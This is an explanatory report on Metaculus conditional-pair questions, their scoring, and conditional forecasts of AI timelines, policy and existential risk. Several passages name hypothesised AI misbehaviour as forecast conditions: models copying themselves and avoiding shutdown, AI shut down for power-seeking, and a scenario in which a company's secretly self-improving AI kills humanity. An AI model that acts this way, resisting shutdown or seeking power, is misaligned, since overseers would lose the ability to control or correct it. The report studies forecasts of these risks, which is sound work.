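# Metaculus conditional pairs and conditional forecasts of AI outcomes

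## What is a conditional pair, and how is it scored?

A conditional pair is a type of question on Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, in which forecasters give two probabilities for the same event, one assuming that a second event happens and one assuming that it does not. Metaculus introduced the format in February 2023, and forecasters have since applied it to artificial intelligence. For example, one pair concerned when OpenAI would announce GPT-5, depending on whether a member of Congress introduced a bill limiting language models.

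Physicist Anthony Aguirre and astrophysicist Greg Laughlin founded Metaculus, which went online in 2016. Each question has written criteria for deciding the outcome, and once the outcome is known, Metaculus "resolves" the question and scores everyone who answered. According to the Metaculus FAQ, people enter probabilities directly, and the site combines them into a community prediction, which is the median of the individual forecasts, with recent ones counting for more. The site resembles a prediction market, but in a market people buy and sell shares with real or virtual money, and the price serves as the forecast.

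A conditional probability, written P(A|B), is the probability of A after learning that B is true. Metaculus (2023) illustrated this at the launch of conditional pairs with two questions about search companies. The parent question, whose outcome is the condition, was whether Bing, Microsoft's rival to Google, would reach 5% of the search market by March 2024. The child question, which people forecast under each outcome of the parent, was whether the market value of Alphabet, Google's owner, would fall below $1 trillion by 2025. Forecasters gave Alphabet's fall a 56% probability if Bing reached 5% (the IF YES branch) and 44% if it fell short (the IF NO branch), a gap of 12 percentage points.

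Those two figures were based on very little forecasting. Schoenegger (2023), in *Will Alphabet’s (GOOG) market capitalisation fall below $1 Trillion by 2025?*, put the child question to forecasters on 19 February, and Metaculus was quoting both percentages the next day. This report uses them only to illustrate the format, not as a forecast. The gap between them measures how far forecasters expect the two events to go together, not what effect Bing's growth would have on Alphabet. Metaculus told people writing new pairs that a single factor driving both events was as good a reason for a pair as a causal link between them.

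### How the forecasts fit together

The two branches and the parent's probability together fix the probability of the child. The rule is the law of total probability:

P(A) = P(A|B) × P(B) + P(A|not B) × P(not B)

If a forecaster accepts the 56% (IF YES) and 44% (IF NO) forecasts and gives Bing a 10% chance of reaching its target, the chance that Alphabet falls below $1 trillion is 0.56 × 0.10 + 0.44 × 0.90 = 45.2%. This is close to the IF NO figure because the forecaster considers the IF NO outcome nine times as likely.

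Forecasters can use this to catch their own mistakes. Anyone who holds those branch forecasts and also puts the child question at 60% is being inconsistent, since no weighted average of 56 and 44 equals 60. Errors are harder to see when the child forecast falls between the two branches. With the parent at 10% and the IF NO branch at 44%, for example, a child forecast of 50% would require an IF YES forecast of 104%. The forecaster has to change at least one of the numbers, and working out which one is often useful in itself.

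The test is less strict for a crowd. Different people may forecast the parent, the child and the pair at different times, so their medians need not agree. A mismatch between community predictions may mean only that few people have revisited the pair recently.

The same equation leaves room for a good deal of hidden disagreement. Three people could all put Bing's chance at 10% and Alphabet's fall at 45.2%, and look identical on the two ordinary questions, while holding quite different views of the search business:

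| View of the search market | IF YES | IF NO | Implied P(A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing grows at Google's expense | 56% | 44% | 45.2% |
| Bing's share has no bearing on Alphabet's value | 45.2% | 45.2% | 45.2% |
| Bing reaches 5% only in a boom that lifts every search company | 20% | 48% | 45.2% |

Metaculus said a main reason for building the feature was that a pair makes such differences visible, so people can argue about them and eventually use scores to distinguish them.

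Nearly all of the disagreement is in the IF YES column. With the parent at 10% and the child at 45.2%, the IF YES forecast can be anywhere from 0 to 100%, while the IF NO forecast must be between about 39% and 50%. So when a condition is unlikely, most of the information a pair adds to the two ordinary questions is in the IF YES forecast, but Metaculus will probably never score that forecast.

### Resolution and scoring

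Forecasting on both branches stops when the parent question closes, even if the child question stays open for years. In the GPT-5 pair, Metaculus' *Legislation Limiting LLMs Introduced?*, the parent was whether a member of the US Congress would introduce legislation before 1 January 2024 limiting the use of large language models. Once that question closed, nobody could change a forecast on either branch, but the pair could not resolve until OpenAI's announcement. A pair therefore records what people believed before they knew whether the condition would come true. Forecasters can continue on the ordinary child question, which by then is equivalent to the branch that matches the parent's outcome.

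When the parent resolves, Metaculus annuls the branch whose condition did not come true, closing it without a score. It scores the other branch like any yes-or-no question once the child resolves. In the FAQ's example, the parent is rain today and the child is rain tomorrow. If it rains today, Metaculus annuls the IF NO branch. If tomorrow is then dry, the IF YES branch resolves No, and everyone who forecast it gets a score.

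The basic measure is the baseline score, which compares a forecast with a know-nothing guess of 50%. The definition in Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* for a yes-or-no question comes to

baseline score = 100 × (1 + log₂ p)

where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. A forecast of 50% earns 0 either way, and complete certainty in the right answer would earn 100. Errors cost more than successes pay: in the August 2026 version of Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, where the baseline score is unchanged, a forecast of 80% earns +68 if the event happens and −132 if it does not. Metaculus accepts forecasts only between 0.1% and 99.9%, which caps the worst possible result at −897.

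The forecast on the IF NO branch is 44%, so if Bing falls short and Alphabet drops below $1 trillion, p is 0.44 and the score is about −18. If Alphabet instead stays at or above $1 trillion, p is 0.56 and the score is about +16.

Metaculus used the unlucky version as its worked example in the announcement, but the opposite happened. The parent, Metaculus' *Will Bing's search engine market share be at least 5% in March* (2023), drew 225 forecasters and resolved No, so Metaculus did not score the IF YES branch and its 56%. The child, with 89 forecasters, resolved No on 17 January 2025. A forecast of 44% on the IF NO branch, kept unchanged from the first day to the last, would have earned the +16. Most people's scores would differ from that, because Metaculus averages a score over the whole time a question is open, counts the time before a person's first forecast as zero, and weights each revision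 by how long it stood.

The formula is a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters get the best score on average by entering the probability they believe. Someone who thinks Alphabet's fall is 44% likely can expect about +1 point for entering 44% and about −5 for entering 30%. In tournaments, Metaculus ranks people by a peer score, which uses the same logarithm but compares each forecaster with the others on the question instead of with a coin flip.

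### The weak incentive on unlikely conditions

Because an annulled branch pays nothing, the points a forecaster can expect from a pair depend on how likely the parent is:

expected score = P(B) × (expected score on IF YES) + P(not B) × (expected score on IF NO)

Suppose the parent has a 2% chance of resolving YES, and an afternoon of research would improve a forecast on either branch by 20 points, roughly the gain from replacing an uninformed 50% with a well-founded 76%. The expected gain is 0.98 × 20 = 19.6 points if the research goes into the IF NO branch, and 0.02 × 20 = 0.4 points if it goes into the IF YES branch. The Bing question ended with a community prediction of 0.5%, which would reduce the expected gain on the IF YES branch to 0.1 points.

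A careless forecast therefore loses few points on average when the branch is unlikely to be scored. A forecaster who believes the probability is 56% but enters 90% loses about 56 points on average if Metaculus scores the branch. If the branch's condition has only a 2% chance of being met, the expected loss is about one point. Peer scores don't fix this, because an annulled branch adds nothing to them either.

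Multiplying every possible score by 0.02 does not change which answer scores best, so the scoring gives no reason to expect forecasts on unlikely branches to lean in a particular direction. The honest answer still scores best, but by a smaller margin, which leaves forecasters with less incentive to think hard. How much that matters depends on why people forecast. Points are surely not the only reason, since some people care about the subject and some want to look sensible in the comments. A careful forecaster may take as much trouble over a 2% condition as over a 50% one, but the scoring system gives little reason to expect it.

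A thin track record is, to my mind's eye of the arithmetic, the more stubborn difficulty.

Out of a hundred pairs whose parent questions each have a 2% chance of resolving YES, about two will produce a score on the IF YES branch. The other 98 IF YES forecasts will go unscored, and two results are too few to judge how good forecasters are at such questions. If each parent had a 30% chance instead, about thirty of the IF YES forecasts would be scored.

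### History of the feature

Metaculus's announcement page gives 26 February 2023 as the launch date for conditional pairs, but the feature was live by 20 February. That day, *Metaculus Introduces New 'Conditional Pair' Forecast Questions for Making Conditional Predictions* (christian, 2023), a Metaculus staff member's post on the Effective Altruism Forum, linked to the page, and a colleague told a reader that only administrators could create pairs for the time being. The feature cannot have launched much earlier, because the example pair used the Alphabet question, which opened on 19 February.

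At first both parent and child had to be yes-or-no questions. On 31 March Metaculus added histograms, so that visitors could see the spread of forecasts on each branch as well as the median. Users could submit their own pairs, subject to review by moderators, from 21 April, according to christian (2023), in *christian's Quick takes*. (The announcement page gives the date as 16 February, which is before the launch.) In May Metaculus added child questions with a number or a date as the answer, though the parent still had to be a yes-or-no question. *Metaculus Introduces Conditional Continuous Questions to Explore Relationships Between Events* (christian, 2023) gives the example of the date on which humans reach Mars, depending on whether SpaceX's Starship reached orbit that year. From September, users could also build pairs out of subquestions, which are closely related questions that Metaculus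 groups on one page.

Conditional pairs were popular, at least at the start. After a user survey in 2023, Metaculus reported, "Forecasters love conditional pairs!" That October, it opened the Conditional Cup, a tournament devoted to them. Metaculus later rewrote its whole site and cut or simplified some less-used features. In a post about the rewrite, Sylvain Chevalier of Metaculus called conditional pairs "a first step toward much more powerful tools", including trees that link several conditions. Metaculus released an experimental feature for linking questions in August 2025.

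Metaculus kept the pairs themselves. In October 2025 its FAQ still explained how to create one, though it described both the parent and the child as yes-or-no questions, as they were at launch. A copy of the FAQ's contents list from 20 March 2026, stored on Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus resolution council* page, still lists conditional pairs.

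## What have conditional forecasts said about AI policy, timelines and risk?

Conditional forecasts about AI are mostly unsurprising. Forecasters expect advanced AI to arrive later if companies or governments restrict it, and they expect more regulation after a disaster. They also see more danger if advanced AI arrives early than if it arrives late. But most of these forecasts come from very few people. The six AI pairs below drew between 11 and 52 forecasters each, and a typical question at a 2023 workshop on AI policy drew five or six.

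### AI pairs on Metaculus

In the table, AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work, and compute means the computing power used to train and run AI.

| Condition (parent) | Event (child) | IF YES | IF NO | Forecasters | Resolved so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three AI labs constrain capabilities before 2026 | Date of AGI | May 2030 | April 2028 | 15 | Parent No |
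| US restricts compute before 2026 | Date AI can develop AI software | July 2028 | April 2027 | 12 | Parent No |
| AI reaches parity with human intelligence by 2040 | US restricts compute before 2050 | 30% | 15% | 52 | Neither |
| Language model passes a test of autonomous replication before 2025 | Training paused over a dangerous capability | 3% | 1% | 28 | Parent No, child No |
| AI wins a coding competition in 2024 | Frontier open-source AI | 20% | 20% | 18 | Parent No, child Yes |
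| US bans TikTok or forces its sale | US-China AI treaty | 1% | 5% | 11 | Parent Yes, child No |

Five of the parent questions have resolved, so the forecasts in those pairs are final. The parent questions in the first two pairs had a deadline at the end of 2025. The last three pairs belonged to the Conditional Cup, which ended in December 2024. The forecasts on the parity pair are undated.

On the first pair, Metaculus forecasters expected AGI 25 months later if three labs constrained capabilities than if they did not. The labs did not, so the forecast that applies is April 2028. Far more people answer Metaculus's ordinary question about the date of AGI. In October 2026 it had about 1,900 forecasters and a median of November 2030. That is two and a half years later than the pair's 15 forecasters expected without the constraints, and later even than they expected with them. This discrepancy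 is bigger than the gap between the pair's two branches. Some of the 15 may have changed their minds since, and the larger crowd may think differently.

The second pair, with 12 forecasters on Metaculus, has a 15-month gap in the same direction. By September 2025 the community prediction for its parent question was 0.6%, so hardly any points depended on the IF YES branch.

The parity pair has the most forecasters, but its forecasts are inconsistent with those on the ordinary questions. Its 52 Metaculus forecasters gave US compute restrictions a 30% chance if AI reaches parity and 15% if it does not, so the overall chance should fall between those figures. But the child question, haukurth's *Will the United States place restrictions on compute capacity before 2050?*, stood at 42% in October 2024, with 100 forecasters, and at 39.9% in 2026. The parent question, Anthony's (2016) *Will there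 be Human-machine intelligence parity before 2040?*, was at 96% in November 2025, which combined with the pair's forecasts implies 29.4% for the child. To be consistent with 96% and 39.9%, the IF YES forecast would have to be between 37% and 42%. The ordinary question on compute restrictions has about twice as many forecasters as the pair, so the pair is probably less reliable.

Of the three Conditional Cup pairs, the one on autonomous replication is closest to a safety policy question. Its condition was that a language model passes a test of whether it could acquire resources, copy itself and keep itself running. Metaculus forecasters thought a pass would raise the chance that a developer paused training, but only from 1% to 3%. In the TikTok pair, forecasters thought an AI treaty with China was less likely if the US acted against a Chinese-owned app. Presumably they saw a ban as a sign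 of bad relations, which would make a treaty harder whatever happened to TikTok. In the coding pair, forecasters gave both branches 20%, so they saw no connection between the competition and open-source AI.

Some of Metaculus's other AI pairs show how a forecast that is no longer updated can go out of date. Metaculus (2023) opened one on 20 November 2023, three days after OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. It asked how likely OpenAI was to announce by 30 June 2027 that it had solved the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence (getting AI far more capable than people to behave as intended) if Altman did or did not become the next permanent chief executive. In December 2024 Metaculus still showed 11% under one of the two conditions. By June 2026 Metaculus's forecast for the same question without the condition was down to 1%, so anyone who took the 11% as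 current would have been badly misled.

### The Conditional Cup and the question of accuracy

Metaculus' *Conditional Cup* (2023) was the best chance of a track record for conditional forecasts. Metaculus said it opened the tournament with two pairs and planned to add one a week from 18 October 2023 to 31 December 2024, about 60 in all, and then name a champion. The pairs were to cover many subjects besides AI. A search found no published results.

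Three of the AI pairs in the table have a branch that Metaculus could score. If the final community forecasts had been in place from the first day, the baseline scores would be about +99 for the pause in training, +99 for the treaty and −132 for open-source AI, an average of +22. The open-source result alone makes the forecasters look mediocre rather than excellent. If that question had resolved No, its score would have been +68 and the average +88.

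The two successes are also weaker evidence than they look. If the pause and the treaty had each had a 20% chance, a forecast of 1% would have been far too low, but there would still have been a 64% chance that neither happened. Metaculus also scores only one branch of each pair, so no single result can show whether the gap between the two forecasts was right.

Ordinary AI questions have a longer record. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) assessed forecasts that the grantmaker Open Philanthropy had commissioned in 2019. Of the 111 questions, 69 had clearly resolved, far more than the three conditional ones.

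### The 2023 workshop

Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, held a two-day workshop on AI policy in 2023. Aldred (2023) published the results that May in *AI Risk & Policy Forecasts from Metaculus & FLI's AI Pathways Workshop*. About 20 people took part, including subject experts and Pro Forecasters, whom Metaculus selects for their forecasting records. Aldred described the forecasts as having "low to moderate resilience", meaning that further thought or evidence could easily change them.

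The organisers began with four scenarios for 2030. In "The Pause Perdures", society has chosen not to build systems much more capable than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, and enforces the limit. In "Gatekeeper", an international body controls a single, arguably superintelligent system that helps prevent rival systems. In "Accelerando, Diminuendo", competing companies build many powerful systems, people hand over more and more decisions, and around 2028 life starts getting worse for reasons few understand. In "Crash on Takeoff", a company secretly uses AI to improve AI until people are no longer involved, and humans go extinct.

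Experts then listed developments that could push the world towards each scenario and ranked them. For the top twenty or so, the organisers looked for government policies or agreements between labs that might matter, and wrote questions about those. Most of the questions concerned either the chance of a policy after some event, or the chance of a dangerous development with and without a policy. The main conditional medians were:

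| Event | Condition | Condition met | Condition not met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive self-improvement through agent wrappers | API restrictions | 67% | 90% |
| Recursive self-improvement through agent wrappers | API restrictions and export controls on models | 60% | 90% |
| US compute restrictions by 2025 | A moderate AI catastrophe happens first | 30% | 10% |
| More than 10 labs at the frontier in 2030 | US compute restrictions | 68% | 51% |

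A wrapper is software that lets a language model plan and act in a loop, as Auto-GPT did in the spring of 2023. The worry was that such a system would rewrite its own wrapper, and so become better at rewriting it. An API is the interface through which programs call a model, and the proposed restriction would stop models from calling their own API. The export controls would make it illegal for anyone in the US to open-source a model above a certain level.

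Aldred concluded that raising the chance of API restrictions could have a high impact, at least for someone worried about self-improving agents. (Whether a gap of this kind supports a conclusion about what a policy would do is a separate problem.) But the workshop's other numbers suggest that API restrictions would do little alone. Participants gave a 7% chance to API restrictions by 2027 and a 5% chance to API restrictions together with export controls. So in five of every seven cases with API restrictions, the export controls would be there too. If x is the probability of self-improvement with API restrictions alone, then

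67% = 5/7 × 60% + 2/7 × x

which makes x about 85%, only slightly below the 90% for no API restrictions. With so few people behind each median, and perhaps different people behind each, this is a reason for caution about the 67% more than a finding about export controls.

The forecast about catastrophes depends on a broad definition. A "moderate" catastrophe was any disaster, or series of disasters within 30 days, that led a head of state, cabinet member or similar official from one of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council to publicly express concern. Participants put the chance of one by 2030 at 80%, and the chance of a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by then at 2%. They often explained the jump from 10% to 30% by saying that a warning shot would win support for policies that were politically infeasible.

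Some of the forecasts can now be checked. The US did not restrict compute by 2025, and the Metaculus question with a deadline a year later also resolved No. That outcome is consistent with a forecast of either 10% or 30%, and it isn't clear which of the two it tests, because Aldred's definition leaves open what counts as a disaster.

Participants gave only a 15% chance that reporting large training runs would become mandatory by 2026. This arguably happened within six months, when President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report their largest runs to the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Participants gave a 45% chance to an open-source equivalent of GPT-4 by 2027, and Metaculus has already resolved its question on frontier open-source AI as Yes. They gave a 50% chance that three of the largest labs would issue a joint statement before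 2027 committing them to constrain development or deployment. The similar Metaculus question in the first row of the earlier table had a deadline a year sooner and resolved No.

The workshop gave a 16% chance that the US and China would sign a treaty by 2030 requiring each to be open about large training runs. Later forecasts are similar. In July 2025 the community prediction in Metaculus' *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024) was 19% by 2030, for any treaty that controls or monitors AI development. The workshop did worse on China's technical progress, at least in the story that one group wrote to flesh out "The Pause Perdures", in which China stays at least five years behind. But *Will there be a Frontier AI lab in China before 2026?* (dschwarz and will_aldred, 2023) resolved Yes in May 2024.

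### The 2025 AI Pathways questions

In 2025 the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes emerging technologies, published AI Pathways, a pair of scenarios written by Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers. The project has the same name as the earlier workshop and also involved Metaculus, but it did not produce conditional forecasts. In the Tool AI scenario, people get many of the benefits expected of AGI from powerful systems with limited ability to act independently. The d/acc scenario describes decentralised progress with an emphasis on defensive technology.

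The accompanying Metaculus questions are indicators "based on key milestones in each future". Each forecast gives a milestone's overall probability, whichever future the milestone belongs to. Measuring how strongly a milestone points to Tool AI would require its probability if the world is on that path, its probability if it isn't, and a way to decide which path the world had taken. This makes a scenario with a dozen features hard to use as a parent question. The institute offered $5,000 for the best comments on the questions, so the money rewarded explanation rather than accuracy.

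### Risk after AGI arrives

A search of Metaculus found no pair with an AGI date as the parent and a catastrophe as the child, which would be the most direct way to ask whether early AGI is more dangerous. In Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute offered four pairs about AI causing a collapse of the human population, but their conditions were not AGI dates.

Metaculus' *Five Years After AGI* (2024) is a series of 33 questions about the world five years after AGI arrives. The best known is will_aldred's *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (2024). Its median community prediction was 1% from 70 forecasters in October 2024, 2% from 142 a year later, and 1% again from 168 by October 2026. The mean in October 2024 was 13.2%, so a minority must have given very high figures.

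The scoring also favours low answers here, which it does not do on the unlikely branch of a pair. If the answer is Yes, nobody will be alive to lose points, so a forecaster who cares only about points should enter the minimum of 0.1%. Someone who believes 10% and enters it would earn about +85 if humanity survives, compared with almost +100 for entering 0.1%. Most people who answer such a question probably don't care much about 15 points, but the incentive can only push forecasts down.

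The extinction question has only one branch, the probability of extinction within five years of AGI. There is no forecast for the same years without AGI, so the question doesn't show how much of the risk is associated with AGI. The other questions in the series also have one branch, and by default they also assume that AGI has not caused extinction. Under these conditions, Metaculus forecasters in October 2026 expected the world economy to grow 7.4% a year and 39.7% of the US population covered by the employment statistic to be employed, compared with about 60% recently. The growth forecast came from 35 people and the employment forecast from 28.

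An older exercise does compare arrival dates. In September 2022 a forecaster, elifland (2022), in *Forecasting thread*, asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum for the risk of existential catastrophe from AI if AGI arrived in each of five periods. An existential catastrophe means extinction or some other permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. The forecaster's own answer also gave a probability for each period, which makes it possible to work out the total:

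| AGI arrives | Risk if it does | Chance of arriving then | Contribution to total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 65% | 1% | 0.65% |
| 2025 to 2030 | 60% | 8% | 4.80% |
| 2030 to 2040 | 55% | 28% | 15.40% |
| 2040 to 2060 | 50% | 25% | 12.50% |
| After 2060 | 45% | 38% | 17.10% |
| Total | | 100% | 50.45% |

This is the law of total probability again, with five branches instead of two. elifland had started from an overall risk of about 50% and translated it "very roughly" into the five periods, so the total checks the arithmetic but doesn't independently support the 50% estimate. elifland reasoned that more time would allow more technical work on alignment but could either help or hurt cooperation between developers. On these numbers timing matters only moderately, since moving all the probability to 2025–2030 would raise the total to 60%. Other readers' answers for the earliest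 period ranged from 3% to 99%.

The thread soon led to a Metaculus question in which the risk falls much faster as AGI arrives later. In late 2025, *How does the level of existential risk posed by AGI depend* (2022) showed a risk of 50% if AGI arrives in 2025–2029, 28% for the 2030s, 16% for 2040–2059 and 15% for the rest of the century. Weighting these figures, and Metaculus' 50% for arrival before 2025, by elifland's probabilities of arrival gives a total risk of 22%. If AGI were certain to arrive by the end of 2029, the total would be 50%.

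That 50% is also far above the 1% chance of extinction within five years of AGI. The two forecasts are compatible, because an existential catastrophe could leave survivors or come decades after AGI, but those cases would have to account for most of the 50%. It is more likely that the two questions attracted people with very different views.

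## Which conditions tell us most about AI risk?

People who disagree sharply about existential risk cannot wait for the outcome to settle the matter, so it would help to know which earlier events should change their forecasts. A useful condition has a large gap between the forecasts on its two branches and a reasonable chance of coming true. If the condition is very unlikely, forecasters will nearly always end up on the IF NO branch, close to where they started, however large the gap.

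### Value of information

Value of information takes account of both how far a forecast would move and how likely it is to move. McCaslin, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, define it as the improvement in logarithmic score that a forecaster expects on the child question from learning the answer to the parent. If p is the current forecast on the child question and q is the forecast on one of the branches, the expected gain on that branch is

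D(q) = q × log₂(q/p) + (1 − q) × log₂((1 − q)/(1 − p))

and the value of information is the average over the two branches:

value of information = P(B) × D(IF YES) + P(not B) × D(IF NO)

Multiplying this value by 100 converts it to the points used in Metaculus's baseline score. No condition can be worth more than settling the child question outright, which is worth −p × log₂ p − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p). Dividing a condition's value by this maximum gives its percentage of the maximum.

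Suppose a forecaster puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 10%, and compare two made-up conditions:

| Condition | Chance | IF YES | IF NO | Value in points | Percentage of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare and dramatic | 0.1% | 90% | 9.9% | 0.25 | 0.5% |
| Common and mild | 50% | 15% | 5% | 2.1 | 4.5% |

The rare condition has a gap eight times as wide, but it is worth only about an eighth as much because it comes true one time in a thousand. If it did come true, the forecaster would gain 254 points.

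A rare condition can still score well if much of the risk lies in the worlds where it comes true. One participant in the study gave a condition a 0.5% chance and said it would raise the risk of extinction from 0.1% to 10%. This condition scores 25% of the maximum because half of the participant's total risk lay in the worlds where it came true (0.5% × 10% = 0.05%). The rare condition in the table scores under 1% of the maximum, though the two are almost equal in points, at 0.29 and 0.25. The percentages differ because someone who starts at 0.1% is already nearly certain that extinction won't happen and could gain only 1.1 points from knowing the outcome, compared with 47 for someone who starts at 10%.

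### The conditional trees study

To find informative conditions, the Forecasting Research Institute interviewed 21 experts on AI or existential risk and three superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. The interviews took place between May 2022 and October 2023 and lasted about an hour each. Interviewers first asked for the probability that AI would cause the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100. They then usually asked for an event that was at least 10% likely and would raise that probability a lot, followed by further events at later dates. The result is a conditional tree, in which each event changes the probability of what comes after it.

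The institute's staff turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each. The researchers drew up a shortlist from these snap judgments and from rankings by colleagues standing in for the experts. The superforecasters then had about 20 minutes for each shortlisted question. They gave the probability of the condition and the IF YES forecast, and these two numbers and their overall risk estimate determine the IF NO forecast. They also rated ten popular AI questions from Metaculus and Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money.

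Nine of the 13 interview questions that got the longer treatment scored higher than all ten platform questions. Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative (p = .025, meaning that a difference this large would be unusual if the two kinds were really alike). For later questions the ratio was eleven, but the evidence for a real difference was weaker (p = .10). The table gives some of the scores, as percentages of the maximum, with those of a separate group of experts:

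| Condition | Deadline | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills over a million people and the response fails | 2050 | 6.34% | Not asked |
| AI shuts many people out of money, voting or free movement | 2030 | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Deep learning revenue doubles every two years | 2030 | 1.68% | 0.64% |
| Developers shut down an AI for seeking power | 2050 | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| No aligned AGI exists | 2070 | 0.37% | 14.71% |
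| OpenAI announces it has solved alignment (platform) | 2027 | 0.28% | Not asked |
| AI reaches parity with human intelligence (platform) | 2040 | 0.14% | 4.19% |

Each of the top two conditions ranks that high because of one person's answer. The second scored 25% with the participant described above, while the other seven participants' scores average about 0.5%. None of the differences between individual questions was statistically significant, and McCaslin and colleagues present the ratings as a demonstration of the method.

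The nine-to-one result is less surprising than it sounds, because people are drawn to platform questions by interest in the answers, and nobody had chosen those questions to be informative about extinction. The result also applies only to superforecasters who were sceptical of the risk, whose forecasts averaged 0.25%. The 11 experts, who averaged about 17%, rated only two of the platform questions, and they found the one on human parity more informative than most of the interview questions they saw.

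For the experts, conditions with deadlines between 2050 and 2070 averaged 5.9% of the maximum, compared with 0.63% for those with deadlines by 2030 (p = .043). If that is right, the people most worried about AI expect most of the useful evidence to arrive decades from now, when it may be too late to act on it.

The one-minute judgments were a poor filter. They eliminated the question about a million deaths, which later ranked first. A question about AI buying goods and services by itself, drawn at random from the bottom half, ranked second among the experts' 2030 questions. So the 62 conditions that were not examined further may well include better ones.

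Nobody knows how good people are at forecasts like these. When the starting risk is a fraction of a percent, a change of a tenth of a percentage point can double it, and no track record shows that anyone can make such fine distinctions about 2100. Forecasters in the study often began with answers that broke the rules of probability, rating extinction together with the condition as more likely than extinction alone. The work was also expensive, so McCaslin and colleagues suggest holding shorter interviews, writing one or two questions from each, and perhaps using language models to help draft or filter the questions.

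### The Metaculus series

The institute posted the outcome, four of the most informative indicators and four conditional pairs on Metaculus in August 2024. The forecast for the outcome question, *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000* (lbiii, 2024), was 2% in October 2025, with 76 forecasters. This is between the forecasts of the study's two groups.

The indicators have drawn fewer forecasters. In January 2025, 16 forecasters on Metaculus gave a 7.9% chance of an AI-caused administrative disempowerment before 2030, about half the superforecasters' 16%. (One example would be AI systems stopping at least 5% of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election.) In October 2024, 12 Metaculus forecasters gave a 70% chance that an AI system would be shut down before 2050 for exhibiting power-seeking behaviour, compared with 38% from superforecasters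 and 54% from experts. Metaculus' 2024 question on whether deep learning revenue will double every two years between 2023 and 2030 had 29 forecasters in September 2025 and stood at 40%, after moving 20 percentage points in a week.

The fourth indicator differs from the one in the study. The study's condition was that AI kills more than a million people and the response then fails, which the superforecasters gave a 6% chance. Metaculus' *If, before 2050, AI kills more than 1 million people* (2024) is only about the response, given that the deaths have happened. The forecast was 69% in December 2024 and 80% in October 2025. A conditional pair with this question as the parent compares a bad response with a good one and leaves out the far more likely case in which there is no such disaster, so the study's score of 6.34% doesn't apply to it.

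A search found no current branch forecasts for the four Metaculus pairs. The nearest substitute is a set of prices for the same outcome and conditions in Manifold's *Conditional on the following events, before 2100, will AI cause the human*, apparently set by only two traders:

| Condition | IF YES | IF NO |
|---|---|---|
| Administrative disempowerment by 2030 | 34% | 8% |
| Deep learning revenue doubles every two years to 2030 | 13% | 5% |
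| AI shut down for seeking power by 2050 | 45% | 13% |
| Response to an AI catastrophe is insufficient | 66% | 4% |

These prices are nearly impossible to reconcile. The revenue row implies an overall risk of 5% to 13%, and the power-seeking row implies 13% to 45%. Both can hold only if the risk is exactly 13%, revenue is certain to keep doubling, and no AI will ever be shut down for seeking power. The prices are no guide to what the Metaculus pairs would show.

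### Conditions that would settle a disagreement

A condition can change two people's forecasts without bringing them closer together, if both would move in the same direction. The Forecasting Research Institute looked for conditions that would narrow disagreement about AI risk. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) describes its eight weeks of discussion in April and May 2023 between 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts concerned about AI. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Over that time, the sceptics' median estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%.

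Participants proposed events that could be checked by 2030. One of the strongest was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find models with dangerous capabilities, such as copying themselves and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics wanted to see such capabilities demonstrated, while the concerned group would be somewhat reassured by years of progress without them. Yet the institute calculated that one of the top indicators would narrow a 22.7-point disagreement between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant by only about 1.2 points.

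That may be close to what one should expect, because if a single near-term event were likely to resolve most of a disagreement, people who had already thought about it would probably disagree less. Much of this dispute was over timing. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450, a date they are unlikely to learn much about from anything that happens by 2030. The two groups gave fairly similar chances, 40% and 30%, to a broader set of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years.

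The institute did not ask how the indicators were correlated. If testers find power-seeking, it is presumably also more likely that AI can write and deploy other AI, so the gains from several indicators cannot simply be added up.

### From one condition to a whole scenario

A single pair works badly for scenarios like the four from Metaculus's 2023 workshop. If the parent were "Gatekeeper", the scenario with one internationally controlled system, and the child were extinction, the IF NO branch would combine a world with a lasting pause, one with runaway competition and one where a company's secret project kills everyone. A 20% forecast on that branch could mean a 20% risk of extinction in each of those worlds, or a 20% chance of a world where extinction is certain and no risk in the others.

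The IF YES branch can have the same problem. "No aligned AGI by 2070" is true if AGI arrives by then but is unaligned, or if no AGI arrives by then. In the conditional trees study, this condition raised the experts' estimates of AI risk by half on average and lowered the superforecasters' by a fifth, probably because the superforecasters were thinking mostly of a world without AGI.

Separating the possible worlds requires more conditions, and each yes-or-no condition doubles the number of combinations. Four conditions make 16 combinations, and ten make 1,024. With four conditions, a forecaster needs a probability for each combination and a forecast of the outcome in each. That takes 31 separate judgments: 15 for the combinations, since the last probability must bring the total to 100%, and 16 for the outcome.

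In early 2024, seven of the superforecasters estimated the risk of extinction conditional on four developments: AI-caused deaths, administrative disempowerment, power-seeking and cheap extinction-level pathogens. Their average estimate was 0.94% overall, about 10% if all four conditions came true and about 0.3% if none did. The overall figure was nearly four times the 0.25% in the earlier survey, largely because two of the seven had raised their estimates, one from 1% to 4.2%. To make the tree of forecasts readable, McCaslin and colleagues reduced it to two conditions and four branches, so each branch again averages over different scenarios.

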